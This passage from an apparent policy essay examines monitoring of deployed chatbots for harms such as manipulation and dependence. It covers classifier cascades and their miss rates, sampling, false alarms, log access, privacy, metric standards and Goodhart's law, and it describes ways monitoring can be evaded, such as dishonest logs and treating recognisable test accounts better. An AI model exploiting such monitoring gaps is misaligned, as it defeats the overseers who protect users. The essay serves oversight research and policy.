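Participants also named Goodhart's law as a major challenge, along with the streetlight effect, the tendency to look for answers where data are easiest to get. One asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" The workshops collected opinions and did not test monitors, so they cannot show how common these problems are.

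### Cost and false alarms

Monitoring every reply with a capable model is expensive. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations, which at first added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by screening everything with a cheap check and sending only suspicious traffic to the expensive one.

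Running the second check only on cases that the first one flags saves resources, but the system can miss violations that the second check would have caught. If each check catches 90% of the violations it receives, the two together catch 81%. A company that publishes a rate from such a system should therefore also run the second check on a random sample of the traffic that the first one cleared.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes uses more heavily, so an agent that checks loan applications would get more attention than one that summarises meetings. They also point to cybersecurity, where companies log perhaps one packet of data in 1,000. Sampling at that rate is good for finding patterns in ordinary traffic but bad for catching rare events. If 50 conversations a day involve a serious harm, a sample of one in 1,000 would include one of them about every 20 days. It is also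 difficult to rank uses by risk when the harm is emotional dependence, which may grow out of casual conversations that look like the safest traffic on the service.

People then have to review the alerts. In the example of 590 flags a day, spending five minutes on each flagged conversation would take about 49 hours, and 85% of the flags would be false. Reviewers could read a sample instead, but false alarms also increase with the number of metrics tracked. A single metric crosses a threshold of three standard deviations by chance about once every two years, so a company that tracks 50 metrics would have about 25 false alarms a year. Srikumar and Nguyen warn that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones.

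A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this also makes real problems easier to miss. If the threshold is a legal limit, the company has a reason to prefer a high one. The regulator should therefore see every change to the threshold, along with the alerts that the old one would have produced.

### Who holds the logs

A monitor needs access to conversations, and several companies may hold different parts of them. Stein and colleagues distinguish the developer that makes a model, the host that runs it and the company that builds an app on it. OpenAI has all three roles for ChatGPT. When another company builds an app on a hosted model, both the app maker and the host process the conversations, although users and app makers often expect the host to keep them private. Someone who runs an open model on a personal computer may be the only person with a record of what it wrote.

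A rule aimed only at model developers could miss a companion app that runs an open model on rented servers. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for the logs of AI agents, which would record the model, the tools it used and the data it accessed. An overseer could then combine records from several companies, but only if each company agreed or was required to supply them.

Combining records makes the privacy problem worse. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, since timestamps and activity records can help identify a user even without a name. Stein and colleagues suggest relying on users who consent to donate their data, or on methods that anonymise it. Running the judge on the company's own computers, as Dussert does, keeps the text there, but it also leaves the company in control of the evidence.

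Monitoring conflicts with privacy most sharply when the harm is long-term. To detect growing dependence, a monitor would have to link one person's conversations over months, but good privacy practice is to delete them quickly. A company could link conversations only for a random sample of consenting users, as long as the overseer checked whether those who consented differed from those who refused.

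Outside access alone does not establish whether a monitor works. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and considers how to make the results useful. Evaluators who see only a dashboard can check little more than the arithmetic, but they can discover that the monitor missed something if they can also choose which conversations to read, rerun the judge on them and look through past alerts.

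### What software can verify

Automation is good at confirming that a specific event took place. Software can compare the number of replies with the number of times a safety filter ran and report any gap, or search the text users saw for a required crisis notice. Such checks could give early warning of faults like the reported failure of ChatGPT's teenage safeguards to alert parents, because the number of alerts sent should match the number of cases that called for one.

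Even these checks depend on the company keeping honest logs. A log might show that a filter ran on every reply even though the service ignored the filter's result. Test accounts controlled by the regulator would help, since they show what a user receives. But the company must not be able to recognise them, or it could treat them better than other accounts, as Meta did with regulators' searches for scam ads.

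Software can also confirm that a flag rate changed by running the same version of the judge on stored conversations from before and after. Human labels are needed to establish that the change reflects less manipulation rather than a new writing style. Establishing that fewer people were harmed requires finding out what happened to them. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, the rate of manipulative cues was a poor predictor of people's beliefs and choices, so even a large fall in that rate might have little effect on either.

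An article from London Business School suggests that companies track social outcomes over time and commit money to deal with harms as they appear, much as banks set aside capital for loans they expect to go bad. A bank can estimate its losses because it eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. A chatbot company would need comparable follow-up of its users before it could estimate how much to set aside, but the prospect of paying would give it a reason to collect the data.

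### One standard, or several that expire

Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, respond to the debate in Washington over whether to slow AI development by arguing for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. A common definition and a prescribed judge would make the rates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish comparable, and independent verification would make them harder to falsify.

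Neither feature ensures that the metric tracks the harm, because even an honest verifier would confirm a flawed judge's scores. Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was ground very precisely to the wrong shape. The instruments that tested it before launch were miscalibrated, and nobody carried out an effective independent check.

A single standard also gives every company the same target. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, who wrote the Issues article, expect monitoring after launch to become less reliable, as any metric does under pressure. They propose keeping several metrics, letting each expire unless someone revalidates it, and creating a body mainly to evaluate the metrics rather than the AI systems. Engineers, independent researchers and affected users would periodically ask who is being harmed and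 what would count as evidence of failure.

Their approach has drawbacks too. A company with six metrics can advertise the two that improved, and a regulator deciding whether a product stays on sale still has to weigh all six. Replacing a metric also makes earlier and later results hard to compare, as Jigsaw's unannounced updates to Perspective API did for toxicity scores. The US Food and Drug Administration partly addresses this for medical devices that use AI by having makers specify in advance how they will modify a device and validate each change.

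The two proposals can work together if the standard fixes the procedure rather than a permanent score. A regulator could prescribe the sampling method, the definitions and a small set of metrics for two years at a time. It could run the old and new versions side by side for several months before switching, so that it does not mistake a change in measurement for a change in harm.

Revalidation needs something to compare the metric with. For manipulation or dependence, that could be a follow-up study of flagged and unflagged users, adjusted for how each group was doing at the start. The study would have to begin at about the same time as the metric, because dependence could take most of the two years to appear.
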